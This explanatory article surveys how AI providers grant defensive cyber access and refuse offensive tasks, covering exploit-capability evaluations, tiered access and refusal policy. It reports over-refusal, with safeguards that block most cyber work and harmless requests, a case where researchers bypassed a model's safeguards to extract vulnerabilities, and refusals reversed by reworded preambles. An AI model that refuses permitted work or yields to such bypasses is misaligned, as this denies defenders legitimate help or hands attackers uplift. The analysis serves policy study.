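# How AI providers permit defensive security work and refuse offensive cyber tasks

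## What defenders and attackers use AI models for

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write computer code. The most capable ones can find security flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and write fixes. Both the people who protect computer systems and the people who break into them want this help. In response, providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic let anyone use their models for some security tasks, limit others to users they have checked, and refuse certain uses to everyone.

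A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do something the system should prevent. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Knowledge of either is usually dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Following a single flaw from its discovery until the affected machines are fixed shows why.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

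In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its researchers had used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialised for security work, to find two undocumented flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' JavaScript code. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), an attacker could chain the two flaws to corrupt memory and escape the browser's sandbox, which keeps a website's code away from the rest of the computer. Flaws in V8 matter to almost everyone who goes online, because just visiting a page can make the browser run code written by a stranger.

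People look for flaws in software by reading its source code, feeding it malformed input until it crashes (fuzzing), or, where the maker keeps the source code secret, analyzing the finished program to work out what it does (reverse engineering). The maker's own staff do this, as do independent researchers, some of whom earn rewards for it, intelligence services and criminals. The maker needs to find every serious flaw because an attacker may need only one.

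Next, somebody has to reproduce the flaw by making the failure happen again on another machine with a known version of the software. Maintainers, the people responsible for the software, insist on this because many reports turn out to be mistaken or to depend on an unusual configuration. A proof of concept helps them by demonstrating, as simply as possible, that the flaw is real. For V8, it might be a few lines of script that crash the engine. A crash shows that something has gone wrong in memory, but not that an attacker could control what happens next, so a proof of concept may or may not be a working exploit.

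Most organisations judge a flaw's urgency using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how an attacker would reach the flaw, what access or help from the victim they would need, and how much damage they could do. A large organisation can have thousands of unrepaired flaws at once, and its security team uses the scores to decide what to fix first. Help Net Security reports that Google gave the V8 issue the number CVE-2026-15903 in the public register of known flaws, which attackers can also read.

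Writing an exploit is often the hardest step. For a memory flaw, the attacker has to turn an unpredictable error into reliable operations, such as reading and then changing chosen parts of memory, until the program runs the attacker's instructions. Browsers and operating systems have several layers of protection against this, so a full attack often needs more than one flaw. Defenders also want working exploits, which can settle disputes about whether a flaw is dangerous, or show whether a patch fixes it and whether the alarms go off.

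A patch changes the code to remove a flaw. Attackers study patches too, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Defenders then need to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. Chrome updates itself fairly quickly on most machines, but a hospital scanner or factory controller may wait months for scheduled downtime, and some devices never get the fix.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that is unknown to those who could fix it. Once it is public, it is called an N-day, and it stays useful to attackers for as long as anyone runs the old version. Coordinated disclosure is the customary way to make a vulnerability public with the least harm. The finder reports the flaw privately, the maker prepares a patch, and the details come out on an agreed date. Many finders set a limit of about ninety days so that the maker cannot delay indefinitely.

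### Attacks with permission

Much defensive work consists of attacking. In a penetration test, the owner of a system authorises specialists to try to break in and report the weaknesses they find. Their agreement specifies which systems they may touch and what actions they may take. A red team imitates a real adversary more closely. It may work for weeks, choose its own way in and hide from the staff who guard the network, because the owner wants to learn whether those staff notice. A red team's commands can be identical to a criminal's, because the difference between them is the owner's permission, which is not visible in the code.

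Other defensive tasks look less like crime. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, which announced two levels of access for approved defenders, recommends the company's general-purpose models for vulnerability discovery, secure code review, malware analysis (working out what a piece of hostile software does), incident response (dealing with a break-in) and patch validation. It reserves specialised models for authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. Attackers also want flaws and exploits, so their needs overlap with both lists. Once inside a machine, they want to gain more control over it, move to others on the same network and stay unnoticed.

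### The Critical threshold

OpenAI ties its safeguards to what a model can do, under a set of company rules named the Preparedness Framework. GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, is the first model that the company has placed at the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the launch, sets out two conditions, and a model that meets either one qualifies:

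- The model can, without human intervention, find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

A hardened system is one whose makers or owners have added protections that make it difficult to attack.

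The most direct evidence comes from tests that OpenAI's own experts supervised. People who do vulnerability research with AI usually steer the model by pointing it at promising parts of the code and redirecting it when it gets stuck. To see what Astra could do without this help, OpenAI let the experts monitor safety and check the results but not contribute ideas. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and builds, web access, ordinary research tools such as debuggers, and the ability to run up to 64 subordinate agents.

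One target was a widely used browser. In 29 hours, Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and chained them into an exploit that ran code outside the sandbox. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official stable release that the public uses, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release. It succeeded after 12 more hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the attack began when the browser opened an HTML file, the ordinary format of a web page.

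The other target was the kernel of an operating system, the core program that controls everything else on the machine. Within 12 hours Astra had a working privilege escalation, an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control. An attacker needs some access to the machine before using such an exploit. OpenAI's earlier account describes a chain of several flaws, while the system card describes an exploit that used one of the several flaws Astra had found. OpenAI then had Astra write vulnerability reports and patches, and sent the findings to the maintainers without publicly naming the products.

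Both successes are impressive and relevant to the first condition, but two targets alone are not the "many" systems it specifies. OpenAI also relied on benchmarks and outside testers.

### What the other tests measure

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the results of one such outside tester, Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. In its main test, FrontierCyber, a model tries to reach a concrete goal on real, current software or hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared route. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that test and three others.

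| Test | Who ran it | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Reach a security goal on real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Carry a multi-stage attack through to the end, recovering from setbacks | 27% on average | 59% on average |
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | Reverse engineer a program without its source code (best of four tries) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
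| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Exploit software similar to parts of OpenAI's own internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, while Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Astra's better result on Hard than on Medium suggests that people are not very good at predicting what a model will find difficult. However, neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, which were predicted to be the hardest.

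Astra's successes included a zero-day in a widely deployed open-source database, which let an attacker who could reach the server over the network run commands on it. Another was a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened kernel within two days. OpenAI gave Astra web access, while Irregular's test environments had no connection to the public internet, and the targets may also have differed. Both organisations sensibly withhold details that could endanger unpatched systems, so outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy.

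Astra's highest score was on ExploitBench, and it is also the score that deserves the least trust. The benchmark has 41 N-days in V8. For each, the model receives the vulnerable source code, the patch and a short description, and earns credit for up to 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its choice. A model that runs code of its choice in any of five attempts earns full marks for that flaw. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that all the language models it had results for could reach or trigger the flaws, but that only models since Claude Opus 4.6 had made any progress on the memory operations that an exploit needs. By September Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested.

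OpenAI suspects that contamination inflates this result. The flaws are old, and if the training data covered them, a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. In one task, Astra had the description and patch of a flaw catalogued in 2023 but failed to build a working exploit from it. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used that one to run its code. OpenAI therefore assembled a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still achieved code execution much more often than Sol, with far less output, and found and used two zero-days in the process. It could not have remembered flaws that nobody had reported, so the ability is real even if the perfect score overstates it.

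ExploitGym forbids that kind of substitution. Its 869 challenges cover ordinary C and C++ programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each begins with a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and the model must run code on a remote machine and retrieve a secret value. Partial progress earns no credit, and a second AI system checks that the model used the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. ExploitGym also covers a wider range of targets than ExploitBench, so its stricter scoring explains only part of the difference in results. In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes as stronger at exploits and restricted to authorised security researchers.

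Models quickly reach the ceiling on benchmarks of this kind. For this reason, OpenAI has dropped two that it used for earlier models. Ceiling scores also confused the debate in spring 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability some observers thought was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces part of the confusion to tests on which Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum, which made a large gap in exploit development barely visible. New tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, revealed the gap. Within months, Astra had reached the ceiling on ExploitBench too.

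### The newest models

Anthropic's current models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model with different safeguards, with Fable for all users and Mythos for organisations that apply for access. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) both report that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was already well ahead of Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it published, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

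There is newer and more independent evidence for OpenAI's models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range representing a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company network whose design had passed a security review, and that nobody deliberately planted a way in, so a model must find its own.

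In December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved the Zero Energy cyber test without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. AISI expects to test other companies' models later. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, an attacker could afford to try many networks and fail at most of them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

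AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public can get from them. Thesis9 notes that a setup error had also given GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. No security team was watching the network, which may matter most because Astra was much weaker at evasion than at attack in Irregular's tests of single skills. It succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at vulnerability research and exploitation, but scored 52% at evasion, against 51% for Sol.

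## Why access is split by task and by user

A company that has trained a model with these abilities has three broad options. It can release the model with no special limits on security work, withhold it from all but a few chosen organisations, or split access, so that what the model will do depends on the task and the user. OpenAI and Anthropic now both split access, although Anthropic started by withholding.

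### Release, withhold or split

Unrestricted release gives every defender the model at once, including a volunteer who maintains a small software library and would never apply to a security programme. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares language models to fuzzers. People feared that large-scale fuzzing would help attackers find flaws faster, and it did, but fuzzers later became a standard way to secure open-source software. The researchers expect language models to follow the same course eventually, but think that attackers could benefit first if AI companies are careless about release. Fuzzers find crashes, whereas Mythos Preview also wrote exploits for people who could not have written them. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code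 remotely, and found a complete, working exploit the next morning.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give access to Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It had no plans to release the model generally. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building exploits as a primary reason for withholding it. Anthropic had tested the model on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, without the browser's sandbox. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had produced only two in several hundred attempts.

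Most of what a general-purpose model can do has nothing to do with hacking, and withholding the model blocks those uses too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead describes letting many people use the model and checking their permission only when they use its dual-use abilities. Withholding the model also leaves too many defenders without it. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations would join the original 50 or so, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic said it could not open the model to everyone yet because no developer it knew of had built safeguards that were both strong and precise enough.

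OpenAI had already chosen to split access. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published in February, notes that someone who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to patch the code or to attack it. Restrictions meant to stop attackers had slowed legitimate work, so OpenAI began offering wider access to users who verified their identity. Its April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), rejects both unrestricted release and limiting access to a few organisations. It proposes "controlled acceleration", in which vetting and monitoring become stricter as models become more powerful or more permissive.

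In October Anthropic took a similar approach, introducing three access tiers that determine which cyber tasks each class of users may have a model do. It moved the Glasswing partners to one of these tiers.

### A rule for when to answer

Some simple arithmetic shows why a provider would consider both the task and the user. Suppose that a share p of the people who make a certain request are malicious. An answer to an honest person does an amount of good B, an answer to a malicious one does an amount of harm H, and a refusal does neither. The average value of answering is then (1 − p) × B − p × H. This is positive whenever

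p < B / (B + H).

The table applies the rule to two requests, one for a patch and one for a working exploit. All the numbers are invented. An answer used honestly counts as a gain of 1 in every row, a misused patch as a loss of 9, and a misused exploit as a loss of 999.

| Request | Who is asking | Malicious share (p) | Answering pays if p is below | Average value of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
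| Patch | Anyone | 1% | 10% | +0.90 |
| Patch | Verified users | 0.01% | 10% | +1.00 |
| Exploit | Anyone | 1% | 0.1% | −9.00 |
| Exploit | Verified users | 0.01% | 0.1% | +0.90 |

A provider that looked only at the task would have to refuse every request for an exploit, even from verified users, and would lose the benefit of serving them. If it looked only at the user, it would have to either give exploits to the public or make people prove who they are before helping them with a patch. Verification barely improves the result for patches, and it puts some people off. Even a check that stopped every attacker would do more harm than good for patch requests if it drove away more than one in eleven honest users.

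Checking users is worthwhile for exploit requests, but the check has to be accurate. To reduce the share of attackers from 1% of applicants to 0.01% of approved users, a check that admits every honest applicant can admit only about one in a hundred attackers.

Some requests have hardly any honest use. Suppose that help with deploying ransomware has a benefit of 0.001 to an honest person and that misuse again does harm of 999. Answering then does more good than harm on average only if fewer than about one requester in a million is malicious, and no vetting process can ensure that. It makes sense to refuse such requests even from verified users.

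Researchers at Irregular, the company that tested Astra for OpenAI, have published a more detailed scheme along these lines. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, rate each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much damage that attack could do
- how much the answer could strengthen a defence
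- how often legitimate users make such requests
- how much expertise the answer demonstrates, which matters to attackers and defenders alike because it indicates what they could not have done alone.

In one set of examples, a model contributes little to an attack when it scans a private codebase for common flaws. It contributes meaningfully if the user also asks for exploits, and it carries out almost the whole operation if the user asks it to find targets and run the exploits against them.

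Linder and colleagues' scheme ignores what users say about their intentions, because they found that three leading models refused a request but complied when its preamble was changed, and an attacker can write any preamble. However, without information about the user, the scheme has only weak evidence of how likely a request is to be malicious: requests that honest people rarely make are somewhat more suspicious. They suggest two extensions that would help, which are estimating how often malicious users make each request and giving verified users wider access.

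In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues for checking who the user is, because an institutional affiliation or a government certificate is harder to fake than a story told in a chat. If a provider asks for proof only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing, since anyone who declines gets the same refusal as before. Asking for proof where the model used to answer freely does burden them. Wybitul, whose worked example is about biology, estimates that a basic identity check costs under two dollars per user. He warns, however, that such checks tie people's real names to their questions and can shut out researchers in countries where the required certificates do not exist.

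### Where the rule falls short

Nobody knows the value of H. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by their chance of success and the damage per success, then scaling the result by how the developer releases the model. Ordinary public access counts as 1, restricted access as less, and open weights, which anyone can download and run without the provider's safeguards, possibly as more. For the damage that cybercrime already does, they use an estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, although losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. The harm that one model would add is even harder to estimate, and they describe their own values as illustrative. A tenfold error in H can reverse a decision. If the harm from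 a misused exploit in the table were 9,999 instead of 999, answering would be worthwhile only when p was below 0.01%, and the whole gain from serving verified users would disappear.

The rule also treats the risk from each request as small and independent, but cyber harms are correlated. An exploit for a popular browser works on a huge number of machines, and whoever has it can reuse or sell it. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage. A provider could therefore see good average results for years before the harm from one answer outweighed all the earlier benefits. A provider that wants to avoid catastrophe should require a larger margin than the rule does.

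Users also adapt to the rules. Attackers can break a forbidden task into small requests that each look harmless, or steal a verified user's account. Honest users who meet too many refusals can switch to another company's model or an open-weight one. The share p therefore depends partly on the policy, and a measurement taken before a rule change may be wrong soon after it.

Finally, the value of a refusal is rarely exactly zero. If attackers can already get similar help elsewhere, refusing a defender leaves open flaws that those attackers may exploit. Refusing an attacker also prevents less harm, because H should include only uplift, meaning what the model lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. Both effects strengthen the case for answering as rival models improve.

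### Differential access

Before Glasswing or Trusted Access for Cyber existed, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a strategy to address the harm of refusing defenders. The strategy, called differential access, shapes who can use AI's advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the institute's report on the strategy, argues that AI companies often decided whether to release a capability by considering how people might misuse it, without asking whether important defenders could use it safely. The report calls the resulting danger an "offensive overhang", in which defenders go without the newest capabilities while hostile states develop or steal them.

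The proposal has three levels. Developers should promote access to low-risk abilities, even by publishing the model, and manage access to riskier ones by vetting users. They should deny access by default only for the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would give a small criminal group the power of a state. Even then, some defenders should benefit. In one scheme, the operator keeps the model to itself and uses it to run realistic attacks on other organisations at their request, so that they learn their weaknesses without having the tool.

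In one sample set of tiers, access depends on both the task and the user. Major operating system makers and security vendors get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller vendors and independent researchers can use the model to develop proof-of-concept exploits, but not detailed plans for attacking a particular target. Everyone else gets a model with safeguards on dual-use tasks. Developers choose which defenders get greater access based on how securely they could use the model and how many others depend on them.

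One reason to expect defenders to gain more than attackers from the same ability is that a defender who finds a flaw can remove it for everyone who installs the patch. But this only helps if somebody writes and installs the patch. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing them.

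The security profession's experience with disclosure also favours defence. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the case against relying on secrecy to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy obtains it. Security researchers came to believe that hiding a flaw mostly leaves it for somebody else to find. Coordinated disclosure still gives the maker a head start over the public, and split access does the same for defenders. This precedent is a weaker argument for eventually giving everyone an exploit-writing model, because a patch can fix a disclosed flaw but the model can keep finding new ones.

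The most practical argument for restrictions is that they give defenders time to prepare. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) calls the period between the first demonstration of a dual-use capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". This period may be short. Ee and Kraprayoon put open-weight models about eight months behind the best ones, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments put China either already at that level or slightly less than a year away.

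The R Street Institute, another think tank, argues that a more effective strategy than tiering access exists, since defenders have to find and patch flaws with or without tiers. Defenders do have to do that work, but tiers help determine whether they can start before attackers have the same tools. The restrictions achieve little if nobody uses the extra months for repairs.

### Can finding be separated from exploiting?

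O'Shei (2026) says in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. If so, a provider that lets everyone look for flaws but restricts writing exploits is separating two uses of the same skill.

In spring 2026 the evidence suggested that finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills. Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and the Firefox results support that. On ExploitBench, every tested model could at least trigger the flaws. Cheng and colleagues report that, with the same standard tools, only Mythos Preview went on to run code of its choice, which it did for 21 of the 41 flaws.

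Skill at patching and skill at writing exploits may not stay separate. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute that ability to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at patching. Later models such as Astra are very good at both, so a provider can no longer assume its public model will be bad at writing exploits.

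The split can still work despite this, because it limits what the model hands over, not what it can do. An attacker who gets a bug report with a patch still has to write the exploit. O'Shei's objection matters more when the attacker can have another model write it from the report. As those other models improve, H rises for finding flaws, and the case for letting everyone use the model to find them weakens.

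### Who gets through the gate

O'Shei also objects that vetted access is unfair. Large companies can afford the contracts and compliance work it requires, but their products depend on open-source projects whose maintainers often cannot. Those maintainers then have to deal with whatever the automated tools find. *Asymmetry by Design* concedes that tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and singles out water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities as valuable targets with little money for security.

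Access is also uneven between countries. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lists a few public bodies outside the United States that had been given or offered access, including Britain's AISI and the European Commission, and says that the rest of the world had none. Even approved users abroad depend on US government decisions. R Street reports that Anthropic paused its rollout after a federal decision barred foreign nationals from using the models.

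OpenAI replies that admission should depend on objective checks, such as proof of identity, that anyone can try to pass. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. That is much broader access than Glasswing's, but OpenAI still released the most permissive model at the time, GPT-5.4-Cyber, first to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. For small hospitals and utilities that could not run such a model themselves, OpenAI proposed to work through security firms and government-supported programmes that already serve them.

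Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, so that one repair would also protect people without access. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Those partners came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic had already promised $4 million in donations for open-source projects and invited maintainers to apply for access.

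These replies address the charge of favouritism better than the problem of capacity. A hospital may receive a patch and still have nobody who can install it without disrupting care. Ee and Kraprayoon think neither company has a concrete plan for such places, and want governments to pay for tools and engineers. They point to a US health research agency that is investing more than $40 million in finding and patching flaws automatically for hospitals. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt likewise call both companies' programmes important but limited in scope, and ask the US government to expand them.

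## Which tasks are permitted and which are refused

Most users never apply for special access, so the rules for a model's general release determine what they can do. Anthropic has published the more detailed rules. When it restored access to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, after a suspension of almost three weeks, it listed the tasks that the model's classifiers should and should not block. Classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful.

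### Anthropic's four categories

The list sorts cyber tasks into four categories. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a task's category helps determine whether Fable 5 allows, monitors or blocks a request.

| Category | Test | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Helps attackers far more than defenders, because it is openly criminal, has little defensive value or could do very great harm | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software, writing or debugging malware | Block all of it |
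| High-risk dual use | Could do great harm, but security professionals do it every day | Penetration tests, exploit development, password attacks, moving between machines on a network, finding flaws that other models miss | Block it until Anthropic can limit it to users it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | People use it more for defence than for attack | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing the protocols that encrypt web traffic | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
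| Benign use | Improves security with little or no chance of abuse | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, installing patches, incident response, reverse engineering malware | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic blocks a fraction of low-risk requests, which are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this fraction a safety margin.

Anthropic says that the legitimate and harmful versions of a high-risk task differ only in who is doing the work and who authorised it. Neither is visible to a model that serves the public, so it refuses these tasks for everyone. For the same reason, Anthropic classes security assessments of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems as high-risk, although it classes manipulating a power grid as prohibited use.

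These classifiers do not cover all online crime. An email that delivers malware is prohibited cyber use, but cheating in games, stealing from cryptocurrency wallets, and sending scam emails that only ask for a bank transfer are outside the classifiers' scope. Separate classifiers cover some of these activities.

### Evasion and malware

Defence evasion means getting past the software and people that watch for intruders, for example by disguising a malicious program or altering the logs that record what it did. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders such as red teams regularly use evasion, but prohibits it because the potential harm is so high and real attackers use it so often.

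Evasion often leaves defenders nothing to patch, which is one reason to treat it more strictly than vulnerability finding. In "living off the land", one of the techniques on Anthropic's list, an intruder uses administration tools already on the machine, which the owner cannot remove without hampering its own staff. Defenders also have less need for new evasion techniques because they can test many of their alarms with ones that attackers have already used.

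Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* defines prohibited use as activities that are "almost always used maliciously" and have little or no legitimate defensive application. Evasion does not fit that definition, but Fable 5 refuses it because its test also depends on how much harm a task could do.

Anthropic may since have relaxed its position on evasion for vetted users. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the guide to its access tiers, lists several activities prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Evasion is not on the list, and approved red teams are allowed to imitate real adversaries. However, the list is not exhaustive, so these teams could still be barred from evasion.

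Reverse engineering malware and debugging it can start from the same file and the same question about what the code does, but they produce different results. Reverse engineering ransomware produces a description of which files it encrypts, which server it contacts, and perhaps a mistake in its encryption that lets victims recover their data. Defenders can use that description to detect the program elsewhere. Debugging ransomware makes it work better, which is of little use to a defender.

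The distinction is harder to apply in malware analysis. Some malware checks whether it is running on an analyst's machine and stops if it is. To observe its behavior, the analyst may have to alter it so that it runs, and a classifier could easily misclassify that as an attacker debugging the malware.

In practice, Anthropic is also less permissive than the label "benign" suggests. An October version of the same guide warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on the generally available models. The current version lists malware analysis and incident response among the tasks that approved defenders can do. OpenAI recommends its general-purpose models for both. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes clear that the company's classifiers may block users who have not broken any rule.

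### What has changed since July

The biggest change concerns searching for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5, which also came out in July, the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that software companies ship to customers. Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the model also lets all users search source code, but has a wider safety margin because its cyber abilities are greater.

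Having the source code is a rough sign of owning the program. A company has the source of its own products, while an attacker often has only the binaries. But attackers can also read the source of open-source software such as the Linux kernel, and a hospital that wants to check a scanner may have only the binary. The October guide describes the permitted task as finding vulnerabilities "in your own source code", but the model usually cannot determine whose code it is. The current guide mentions reviewing code, patching known issues and triaging alerts, but not finding vulnerabilities. That may be only a change of wording, since code review normally includes looking for flaws.

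Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, according to Pogorelec. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it considers the new safeguards just as robust. If that is right, most of the requests that are no longer blocked were harmless. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cyber request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

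In October 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work".

### Flaws that other models can find

In July, Anthropic allowed Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find. The company aimed to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means identifying flaws that those models would miss and that typically only top security experts can find.

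The rule applies the idea of uplift, which is that a refusal does little good when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But if only Fable can find a flaw, anyone who gets past its safeguards learns something they could not have learned from another model.

Figures for Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, give an idea of how much such a rule would forbid. Pogorelec reports that an unnamed security firm tested several companies' leading models, and that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by all the others. These are probably the flaws defenders are least likely to find any other way. The gap was smaller in Anthropic's own test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%.

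An incident in June had already shown the limits of this reasoning. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code to demonstrate the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

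The incident was close to harmless when judged by uplift, but neither the US government nor Anthropic decided what to block based on uplift alone. The government responded to the researchers' report with export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

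The line also moves as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it, the company would have treated the incident as serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output gives an attacker nothing new.

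Each new public model can therefore expand the set of flaws that other models are allowed to find. This includes Anthropic's own releases, since it used Opus 4.8 as one of its comparisons. Under such a rule, the least cautious provider sets the standard for everyone. If two companies release equally strong models in the same week, each can justify its permissions by citing the other.

What counts as being able to find a flaw is also unclear, because a model's answers vary between attempts. If a weaker model finds a certain flaw in 2% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Whether the flaw counts as high-uplift then depends on how many attempts an attacker can make.

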